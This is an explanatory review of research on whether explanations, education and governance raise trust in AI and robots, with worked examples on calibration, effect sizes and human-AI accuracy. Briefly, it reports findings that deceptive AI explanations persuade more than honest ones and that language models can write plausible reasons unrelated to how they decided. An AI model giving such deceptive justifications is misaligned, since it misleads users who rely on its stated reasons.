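# Transparency, education and governance as ways to raise trust in robots and AI: what the evidence supports

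## What trust, perceived risk and the three approaches are, and how they are measured

Researchers who study trust in robots and artificial intelligence (AI) examine when people are willing to depend on machines that decide or act with some independence, and what happens when they do. The field began with autopilots and factory controllers and now includes chatbots, medical software, self-driving cars and robots that work alongside people. Public bodies follow this research closely because they fear that people will reject a technology they do not trust. They repeatedly recommend making the systems transparent, educating people about them, and governing the technology.

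Each of the three approaches covers very different measures. Transparency can mean an explanation of why a system gave a particular output, a light that shows where a robot is about to move, or a disclosure, which is a notice that AI contributed to something. Education ranges from a leaflet to hours of practice with one machine. Governance includes certification labels, inspections and laws. Advocates expect all of them to raise trust and lower perceived risk, which is how likely and how bad people think harm from a system would be. Whether they do depends first on what "trust" means, and the word has had several meanings.

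### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and perceived risk

AI researchers most often borrow their definition of trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about workplaces. It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trust differs from prediction because it involves this willingness. For example, employees may be able to predict that their boss will punish anyone who brings bad news, but that makes them less willing to bring it.

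*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applied the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Like the earlier definition of trust as a willingness, this one separates trust from action. Reliance is what a person does with a system, such as following its advice.

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a party deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Mayer and colleagues named ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts), and held that a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. They were describing parties that have a will of their own. A machine can plainly have ability, but goodwill and integrity are easier to look for in the company that makes it.

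A driver using a navigation app illustrates the difference between trustworthiness, trust, reliance and perceived risk. The app is trustworthy if its maps are right and its maker does not route drivers past shops that pay for it. The driver's trust is her willingness to let the app choose the road when a wrong choice would have bad consequences for her. Her reliance is whether she follows its directions. Her perceived risk is her estimate of how likely a wrong turn is and how bad the consequences would be, which is small on the way to the supermarket and large on the way to a hospital. An update may correct the maps and make the app more trustworthy without changing her trust. She may distrust the app and rely on it anyway, because she is late in a strange city and has no other map. Or she may trust it equally on both trips but ask a local for directions only on the way to the hospital, because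 she perceives more risk.

Mayer and colleagues proposed a rule for that last case: a person compares trust with the perceived risk of the situation and takes the risk only if trust is greater. They pointed out that people often cooperate without trust, because someone will punish misbehaviour or because no alternative exists. A strict law could therefore make people use a system without making them trust it. Mayer and colleagues also suggested that strong controls may hold trust back, since observers then attribute good behaviour to the controls.

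### Calibrated trust and well-placed trust

Lee and See begin with cases in which people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its advice when it is right.

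The remedy for both is calibrated trust, which *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do. Lee and See also distinguish resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability; when it is poor, a large improvement in the machine barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions. The driver's trust is well calibrated if she relies on the app on motorways, where it is good, and doubts it on farm tracks, where it is not.

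The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made the same case about institutions. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She argued that we should instead aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the untrustworthy. Her lecture on financial audit, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, explains why. Trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust, and parents who refused the measles vaccine had too little. Nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party gives or withholds it. But an institution can be trustworthy and supply evidence of it that non-experts can judge.

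She also warns in her lecture against expecting governance to raise trust. Over twenty or thirty years, she said, institutions built ever more elaborate systems of accountability while polls reported declining trust. She explains that accountability may improve conduct but produce reports that the public cannot use. This explanation is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence of cause, since scandals and changes in the news media occurred in the same decades. She also relies on polls that she criticises in the same lecture for measuring attitudes that are not based on evidence.

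Her argument does not mean that raising trust is always a mistake. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a user follows it 70% of the time, regardless of whether it is right. The user follows 14 wrong answers and rejects 24 right ones, making 38 errors. If a label or leaflet leads her to follow it 90% of the time, she follows 18 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones, so her overreliance grows but her total errors fall to 26. If the system is right in only 40 cases out of 100, the same change raises her errors from 54 to 58. A trust questionnaire would have shown the same rise in both cases, although the added trust improved decisions only with the more accurate system.

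### Where the recommendation came from

The advice to be transparent, educate and govern predates the current generation of AI. In September 2010 two British research councils, for engineering and for the arts and humanities, brought together roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and artists, who drafted five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the rules with the commentary that first appeared online in 2011. Under the rules, a robot's "machine nature should be transparent", so that an owner can always find out what it really is. The group also wanted safety standards, tests and perhaps a licence and public register, like the one for cars. It asked researchers to engage with the public and to contact journalists who print false stories.

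Bryson (2016), a member of the group, wrote in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the exercise arose from concern that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Winfield (2011), another member, wrote that the accompanying messages would encourage responsibility among roboticists "and hence (we hope) trust" in their work. The published principles cite no study in which a register, a standard or a more transparent robot raised trust.

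The US military research agency DARPA instead aimed for calibrated trust in its explainable AI programme, which invited proposals in 2016, ended in 2021 and funded systems that could give reasons for their outputs. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the questions that a user should be able to answer, including when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, described systems that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. An explanation that made users doubt a bad system would therefore count as a success.

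In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It set out seven requirements, including transparency and accountability, and listed regulation, standards, certification and education as ways to meet them. Its stated goal was trustworthiness, with public trust as the expected result. The British group wanted trust and DARPA wanted calibrated trust, but later papers often cite such documents as if they shared a goal.

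The recommendation is still current. Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, reviewed 41 papers on public views of medical AI and concluded that AI literacy, transparency and explainability ease concerns and foster trust. This was a scoping review, which maps what a literature reports and was not designed to test whether any of these things raises trust.

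### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Most studies measure trust by asking participants to rate statements such as "this system is reliable", usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and averaging the answers. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 45 journal articles that measured trust in AI this way. Thirteen started from the definition by Mayer and colleagues, and another thirteen gave no clear definition. Nearly all measured whether participants saw the system as competent or reliable, and 24 also measured whether they saw it as having qualities such as honesty or benevolence. Two studies can therefore both report that "trust" rose when participants in one thought a program more accurate and participants in the other thought it better-intentioned. Some participants also rated a system they had just done a task with,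 while others read a scenario, recalled past use or gave an opinion of AI in general.

Other methods record what people do. In advice-taking experiments the participant gives an estimate, sees the system's estimate and then answers again. The usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The score measures reliance but doesn't show whether that reliance was wise. To find that out, experimenters need to know which advice was wrong, and they often plant errors so that they can count overreliance and underreliance separately.

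Economists devised the investment game for pairs of people. One player receives some money and decides how much to pass to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the partner decides how much to return. Researchers replace the partner with a robot or an algorithm and use the amount passed as a measure of trust. The game puts real money at stake, but players who enjoy gambling also send more. With physical robots, researchers can observe whether a person hands over an object, stands close to the robot or follows it. In a staged fire alarm, people followed a guide robot away from a marked exit even though it had already guided them badly.

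People's trust ratings often don't match their behaviour, and Lee and See's explanation for this still holds. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic mode but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Another may rely on it because her workload is too heavy, or ignore it because she is confident in her own skill. In a laboratory the stakes are usually low, so following bad advice does little harm, while checking it takes effort.

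O'Neill drew a further reason from opinion polls, which is that people hold attitudes towards types but make judgements about particular cases. A patient may have little trust in doctors in general but trust her own completely. Similarly, a person who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI may follow a navigation app every morning and see no contradiction. A rise in general trust after a public campaign is therefore weak evidence of what the same people will do with a particular system, and a good score on an advice-taking task is no evidence that public opinion has changed.

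### Perceived risk, and how it goes with trust

Perceived risk gets far less attention than trust. Of the 45 studies that Aquilino and colleagues collected, only two name perceived risk among the things they examined alongside trust, and both concern virtual assistants. A handful more asked about something close to it, such as perceived harm, a perceived threat from AI or worries about privacy. The review included only studies that measured trust, so research on risk alone would not appear in it. Even so, there is much less evidence that transparency, education or governance lowers perceived risk than that it raises trust, because few studies of trust also measure perceived risk.

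A large Chinese survey suggests that a measure which raises trust does not necessarily lower perceived risk. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports face-to-face interviews conducted across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. The survey measured four aspects of trust in automated technology: a general readiness to trust it, and beliefs in its competence, benevolence and integrity. People who scored higher on readiness, competence or integrity saw slightly more risk in AI. After the researchers statistically separated the four aspects and controlled for AI literacy, readiness to trust was still associated with higher perceived risk and benevolence with clearly lower risk, while competence and integrity had no detectable association. Higher perceived risk was also associated with slightly more acceptance of AI, whereas Godinho Nascimento and colleagues found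 in the health literature that it is associated with less.

Ding and colleagues explain this as "vigilant trust", meaning that people who are open to AI pay more attention to it and so notice more of both its dangers and its benefits. That may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations. All the answers came from rating scales completed in one sitting, and people who tend to agree with statements will agree both that AI is competent and that it threatens privacy. The researchers ran a standard check for this and found no serious problem, but the check is crude, and the links are small enough that a mild tendency to agree could produce them. The researchers also excluded respondents who answered "do not know" to key questions, which cut the sample from 10,294 to 6,617. Those people probably know the least about AI, and fear and distrust may well go together among them.

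The survey's risk questions covered job losses, privacy violations and biased algorithms, which are dangers to society at large. Mayer and colleagues instead weighed trust against the perceived risk of a single decision, such as taking the app's route to the hospital. A person can believe that AI threatens jobs and still see no risk in letting it suggest a film.

### How to read the numbers

Studies of trust commonly report results as a correlation, r, which measures how closely two things go together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no link) to 1 (they always rise together). In the Chinese survey, acceptance of AI had a correlation of 0.49 with perceived benefits and 0.11 with perceived risk. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other, which is about 24% for benefits and about 1% for risk. By a common rule of thumb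 from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, an r of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

Studies that compare groups usually report d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. Suppose people who saw an explanation rate their trust at 4.9 on average on a seven-point scale, people who saw none rate it at 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.3. Then d is 0.4 / 1.3, or about 0.3. The average person who saw an explanation trusts the system more than roughly 62% of those who didn't, where 50% would mean no difference. Cohen labelled a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' g is d with a slight downward correction, because small samples tend to exaggerate d. Both are also called the standardised mean difference, or SMD. The measures r and d use different scales, so with two groups of equal size, a d of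 0.5 corresponds to an r of only about 0.24.

Every such figure is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how precise it is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval in the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the survey's r of 0.11, with 6,617 respondents, the interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.13. The same r from 100 people would have an interval from about −0.09 to 0.30, so the data would fit a weak negative link, no link or a moderate positive one. A study with a large sample can also establish beyond reasonable doubt an effect that is too small to matter.

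A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average, and I² is the usual measure of how inconsistent those results are. It is the percentage of the variation between results that exceeds what chance alone would produce. Near 0%, the studies look like repeated measurements of one effect. At 90%, almost all the variation reflects real differences between the studies, in their systems, participants or questions, and the average may describe none of them well. A pooled d of 0.3 with a high I² can include some studies in which explanations raised trust a good deal and others in which they lowered it. Because I² is a proportion, however, a set of very large studies can have a high I² even when their results are close together.

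None of these figures shows by itself what caused what. Suppose a survey finds that people who have taken a course on AI trust it more. The course may have raised their trust, but people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to sign up, or a third factor, such as a job in technology, may explain both. A randomised experiment removes the last two explanations by assigning people to the course at random, so that the groups differ beforehand only by chance. Its conclusions still apply only to what the experimenter varied and measured. Many experiments on trust use vignettes, in which people judge written or pictured scenarios whose details the researchers vary at random. A vignette experiment can establish that mentioning a safety certificate makes people rate an imaginary robot as more trustworthy, but researchers would need another experiment to find out how people act around a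 real one.

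## Do explanations make people trust an AI system more?

The US military funded explainable AI so that users would learn when to trust a system. Many developers simply hope that users who receive reasons will trust the system more. But explanations differ greatly in what they tell people, for example about why a loan was refused.

### One refused loan, explained in four ways

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 60% or more. The average applicant scores 70%. A woman with a low income and large debts scores 45%, so the bank turns her down.

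A feature attribution divides the gap between her score and the average among the facts about her. SHAP, a widely used method, takes its rule from game theory, where the rule shares out a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. The program works out what the model would predict if it knew only some of the facts, adds the remaining facts one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each fact makes. Say the model would give her 66% knowing only her income, 55% knowing only her debts and 45% knowing both. If income comes first, it lowers her score by 4 points and the debts lower it by another 21. If the debts come first, they lower it by 15 and income by another 10. On average, income costs her 7 points and debts cost her 18, and these contributions always add up to the whole gap:

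45 = 70 − 7 − 18

The applicant would usually see them as two bars on a chart. The bars show how the model did its calculation, but they don't show whether people with debts like hers fail to repay. Researchers call an explanation of one decision a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example by ranking the facts that matter most across all applicants.

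A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the bank would have lent her the money if her debts had been £4,000 lower. Unlike the bars, this gives her something to act on, but it doesn't show how much her income counted, and other changes might have worked equally well.

An example-based explanation shows her previous applicants who had similar incomes and debts, most of whom did not repay, so she can judge whether they were really like her. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, also count a confidence score as an explanation, although a statement that the model is 80% sure gives no reason for its prediction.

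Finally, a language model can write the loan applicant a paragraph of reasons. In some systems, a method such as SHAP produces the numbers and the language model only puts them into sentences, so an auditor could check the text against the numbers. In others, the language model makes the decision and then writes the reasons. Its paragraph may give plausible reasons for refusing the loan without describing how the model reached its decision. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) calls such text "exoplanations" and warns that it can give users false confidence in things the model has made up.

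### How strongly explanations and trust go together

The usual argument is that explanations help people understand a system, and that people trust what they understand. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) describes this as a common prescription but questions whether explanation has to come before trust. Sometimes nobody can explain the matter to people, and they have to trust instead.

The chain can also break in other ways. The loan applicant may look at the bars and feel that she understands the decision when she does not. Or she may understand it, notice that the model has counted a debt she paid off last year, and trust it less than before. Her loss of trust would be justified, but the bank may not welcome it. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) describes a similar conflict in apps that assess medical symptoms.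 The app should create enough trust for users to follow its advice on where to seek care, which takes pressure off the health system, while the users want to know what is causing their symptoms.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 of the 1,305 studies they considered. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (their text gives 0.194), so explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. The link looks bigger when expressed as a difference between groups. If every study had compared two equal-sized groups, one with explanations and one without, this correlation would equal a standardized difference (d) of about 0.4, and the average person with an explanation would trust the system more than about two-thirds of those without one.

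Atf and Lewis call the link "moderate" in their abstract, but it is "weak" by their own cut-offs. It falls about halfway between small and medium on Cohen's rule of thumb, so neither word is unreasonable, but people who read only the abstract will see the stronger one. A more serious problem is that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust qualitatively, although the inclusion criteria ruled out qualitative studies without statistics. All 30 may have reported some statistics, but it is unclear how they yielded correlations that can be averaged with the rest.

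The I² was 78.3%, so the average correlation of 0.196 probably covers some settings in which explanations went with much more trust and others in which they made little difference or went with less. Studies can also find such a correlation without giving anyone an explanation. In a survey that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust AI results that they found easier to understand, but physicians who liked the idea of medical AI may simply have rated both ease of understanding and trust highly.

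Small experiments that do provide explanations tend to find a rise in trust, but they have weaknesses. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust scores rose whether participants received rules, pictures or sentences about a program that searches for good settings. With rules, the average score rose from 56.4 to 59.9, an effect size (d) of about 0.4. Familiarity with the system also rose, so some of the gain may have come from participants getting used to it. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), players of a loan-approval game reported average trust of 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with feature importance, 3.87 with more context and 4.22 when they could ask questions. Only 15 people took part, three or four for each version, so one person's high ratings could have moved an average by a quarter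 of a point.

### Whether understanding carries the gain in trust

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) measured how explanations affect both understanding and trust. In August 2026, the researchers recruited 128 people online and showed them seven uses of AI, including credit risk assessment, each with a chart of the kind specialists use to explain models. Participants went through all seven twice, once with the chart alone and once with an added text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. The researchers randomised which version came first. After each screen, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction.

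The text raised felt understanding, people's own sense that they understand, from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01, a small gain (d of about 0.27). Trust rose in all seven scenarios, though in one of them the gain could be due to chance. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the checks on attention and honesty, but the gains were about the same among those 75. An earlier round with 63 other people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, found similar gains.

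The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the extra trust came through felt understanding. The text raised felt understanding by 0.351 points, and each additional point of felt understanding went with 0.682 points more trust. Multiplying these gives 0.239 points of the total 0.255-point rise in trust. The remaining 0.016 is indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, the text raised trust almost entirely by making people feel that they understood.

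But the researchers randomised the text, not the feeling of understanding, and they acknowledge that the analysis cannot establish a causal mechanism by itself. Anything that raised both ratings would give the same result. Participants gave both ratings for the same screen, and someone who liked its clear layout may well have rated it higher on both. They also saw every chart with and without the text, so they could guess which version the researchers expected them to prefer.

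The texts also contained more than explanations, because the researchers instructed the language model to end each one with how the system helps real users and to mention improvements in accuracy where it had the figures. In the text about a system that inspects circuit boards, participants read that its heatmaps, which colour the suspicious parts of a picture, had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain the system's verdict on a particular board. The circuit-board scenario produced the largest gain in felt understanding, 0.53 points, and one of the two largest gains in trust. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with a six-part text than on pages without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time in working out the chart, or many of them may have skimmed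 it.

The comparison screens also had charts, so the experiment shows what prose adds to a chart rather than what an explanation adds to a prediction shown alone. It also did not test participants' understanding, so a rise in felt understanding shows only that the text made people feel better informed. Older experiments suggest that very little information is needed for that.

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues published an experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher gave the empty reason of having to make copies. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to software. "Placebic" explanations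 look like explanations but tell people nothing new.

In one study, 30 people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten received no explanations, and ten received real ones, which described how the app used her details to calculate calories and nutrients. The other ten received empty explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On a scale of 1 to 5, the median agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other trust questions, empty and real explanations had the same median. The app also recommended a salad, which the mother dislikes. Four people in each group that received explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

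All the participants had a background in IT. Each group had ten people, and the researchers did no significance tests. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as four against none in about 9% of such experiments. The 2019 result is therefore tentative, and later work supports only part of it.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people in the United States decide at what age fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants saw the best answer after each of ten practice cases. One group also received a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments, another received an empty explanation, and a third received none. Participants then did ten more cases without help. Their answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations,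 3.05 years after empty ones and 2.87 years after none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but those two groups were equally satisfied with the program.

Shymanski and colleagues did not ask about trust, which is different from satisfaction. They also found that people who received empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice than people who received none. But researchers cannot take felt understanding as evidence of understanding, because only the test results distinguished the useful explanations from the empty ones. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Quality Without Usefulness*, which used language models in place of human readers. The models' stated confidence rose because a text was present, not because of what it contained.

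Poor explanations can also lower trust in a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) gave people a program that classified images and explained each result. When the explanations made little sense to a human, participants underestimated the program's accuracy. This probably differs from the diet app result because an empty sentence gives people nothing to object to, while an explanation that points to the wrong part of a picture looks like a mistake. Stakes may matter too. Langer proposed that people look closely at a reason only when something prompts them to, and being refused a loan is a stronger prompt than using a diet app. Plausible but false reasons are harder to catch, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) states its main finding in its title.

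### When the output is wrong

A good explanation should lower people's trust in a wrong answer. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* with 218 German-speaking participants, who rated how well six applicants suited an office job in insurance and finance. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw the system's score. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each of five qualifications had counted for or against the applicant. For the wrong scores, the researchers shifted the bars downwards as well, so a chart might show a strong penalty for an above-average final grade. Participants could have found the error by comparing the chart with the CV.

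The charts raised felt understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5 (d ≈ 0.55), a bigger effect than Truss and colleagues achieved, but stated trust did not rise. The correlation between having a chart and trusting the system was −0.04, and people with charts did not think the system any more competent. The two experiments differ in many ways, but it probably matters a good deal that participants in the hiring study had the CVs and could judge the scores for themselves, whereas the people rating the credit-risk model had little to go on besides the chart and the text.

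Participants trusted the system less when its score surprised them. After each applicant, they rated whether the system had returned a value they expected. Wrong scores surprised them more than accurate ones, and trust was lower for wrong scores (2.53) than for accurate ones (2.97). Once the researchers controlled for surprise, the accuracy of the score had no remaining effect on trust. They had hoped that the charts would make wrong scores more surprising, but found no sign of it.

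This analysis has the same weakness as the one by Truss and colleagues. The researchers controlled whether the scores were accurate, but they measured surprise rather than controlling it, and did so at the same time as they measured trust. Their preregistered plan gave the central role to perceived competence, and they replaced it with surprise while writing the paper. Still, the result fits the definition by Mayer and colleagues, in which trust rests on an expectation.

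The charts changed what people did, but not in the way the researchers wanted. On average, participants' own ratings were 27 points from the system's score when it was wrong and 15 points from it when it was accurate. With a chart, people stayed closer to the wrong scores, but the chart made no detectable difference for accurate scores. Participants did not report more trust in the system, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed their greater reliance on bad output. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy. However, the comparison was exploratory, and all the errors were large and in the same direction, which real errors rarely are.

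### What clinicians report

Medicine is the field in which reviewers have looked most closely at explanations for professionals who must answer for the result.

Rosenbacke and colleagues searched two databases in March 2023, screened 778 articles and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected the trust of practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and raised or lowered it in the other two, depending on the form of the explanation. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be moderate or higher in all ten.

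The count makes the evidence look more favourable than it is, because the five positive results come largely from what clinicians said about explanations. One is the survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. A third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. The three studies that found no effect are just as uneven. One had two physicians, and another had 13 radiologists and used their confidence in their own readings as a proxy for trust. The third was the largest of the ten to show doctors AI advice both with and without an explanation. Its 223 doctors looked at X-rays, some with marks that explained the advice, and the marks had little or no effect on their trust.

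The two mixed studies, both by the same team, give some idea of why results vary. Clinicians who prescribe cancer drugs skipped explanations that were long or redundant, and some looked at an explanation only to confirm what they already thought. They found counterfactual and example-based explanations easier to understand than the other kinds but did not consider the system more competent when it used them, which matches the hiring study, where easier understanding did not improve people's opinion of the system either.

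Reviews from 2026 include newer studies, but their findings are no more consistent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) covers 57 studies, of which five reported neutral or mixed effects on trust. In two of these, adding explanations or fitting the system into the daily workflow did not change how much clinicians relied on it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) concludes that explanations can increase clinicians' confidence, but that a wrong recommendation or a misleading picture often destroys this gain quickly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reports the most encouraging pattern, in which explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. There were exceptions, and clinicians often could not tell which individual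 recommendations were wrong.

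## Do explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad?

An explanation that makes people more willing to accept good advice may also make them more willing to accept bad advice. The doctors in the medical reviews often could not tell which recommendations were wrong. Many developers hope explanations will teach users to spot such errors, but researchers can easily mistake greater compliance for this skill, as a simple calculation shows.

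### Persuasion and discrimination

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer without an explanation and decides whether to accept it. She accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer leaves her with the right one, so she scores 60 + 10 = 70, compared with 80 if she had accepted every answer.

An AI's explanations might simply persuade users to accept its answers, or they might make users better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

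| What she does | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees answers only | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Sees explanations that persuade | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| Sees explanations that help her discriminate | 72 | 6 | 86 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

Persuasive explanations raise the user's score by six points, even though she catches only four of the AI's errors instead of ten. Her score rises because the AI is usually right, but she still does worse than the AI alone. With explanations that help her tell good advice from bad, she catches 14 errors and outperforms it.

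Explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad if they widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a person without explanations accepts 75% of an AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. Explanations that persuade her to accept more answers of both kinds raise these rates to 90% and 80%, narrowing the gap to 10 points. Explanations that help her tell right answers from wrong ones change the rates to 90% and 30%, widening the gap to 60 points. If her overall score improves in both cases, an experimenter who recorded only that score would call both sets of explanations a success.

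Persuasion backfires when the AI is poor, as with the label or leaflet in the earlier example. If the AI were right in only 40 cases and the rates of acceptance stayed the same, persuasion would lower her score from 60 to 48, while discrimination between good and bad advice would raise it to 78.

### What explanations add to the advice itself

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on experiments in which people chose between set options. Participants who received AI advice with explanations did better than those who worked without any support (standardized mean difference 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only slightly better than those who received AI advice without explanations (0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores in an experiment have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the first difference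 is about six points and the second about one.

Even that one point is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The average gain from explanations was 0.28 in the four high-risk studies and 0.05 in the 17 low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero.

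The three forms of explanation did not differ reliably in their effects. Feature attributions, like the bars that the refused loan applicant saw, had an average effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions differed reliably from zero. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be modestly helpful or harmful.

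A few unusual results account for most of the inconsistency between the studies. When Haag removed five of them, I² dropped from 50% to 15%, but the average effect barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.10. Explanations therefore probably did little for overall accuracy in most of these experiments. However, Haag pooled total scores, which combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The same small gain could arise because explanations made people slightly better at telling good advice from bad, or because they made people much more willing to follow AI systems that were fairly accurate. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy mattered, because too few studies reported it or it varied too little.

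Another meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection suggests where the ability to tell good AI advice from bad comes from. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues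 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the AI's. If so, users need some knowledge of the subject to recognise bad advice, and an explanation may not be able to supply it.

The same three researchers have since examined generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they used AI agents to find and read the studies, 420 papers in the October 2026 version. People working with AI again did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is the most favourable finding for explanations in any of these meta-analyses, but the evidence is weak. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number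 of comparisons they made. Studies with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks or participants. The larger gains could also arise if explanations persuaded people to follow a good system, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

### Persuasion in experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, explained why early experiments had made explanations look so useful. In nearly all the experiments they examined, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that pushed people towards its answer would have raised their scores, and leaving the decision to the AI would have raised them further. In a test on deceptive reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people who saw the AI's advice with an explanation 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

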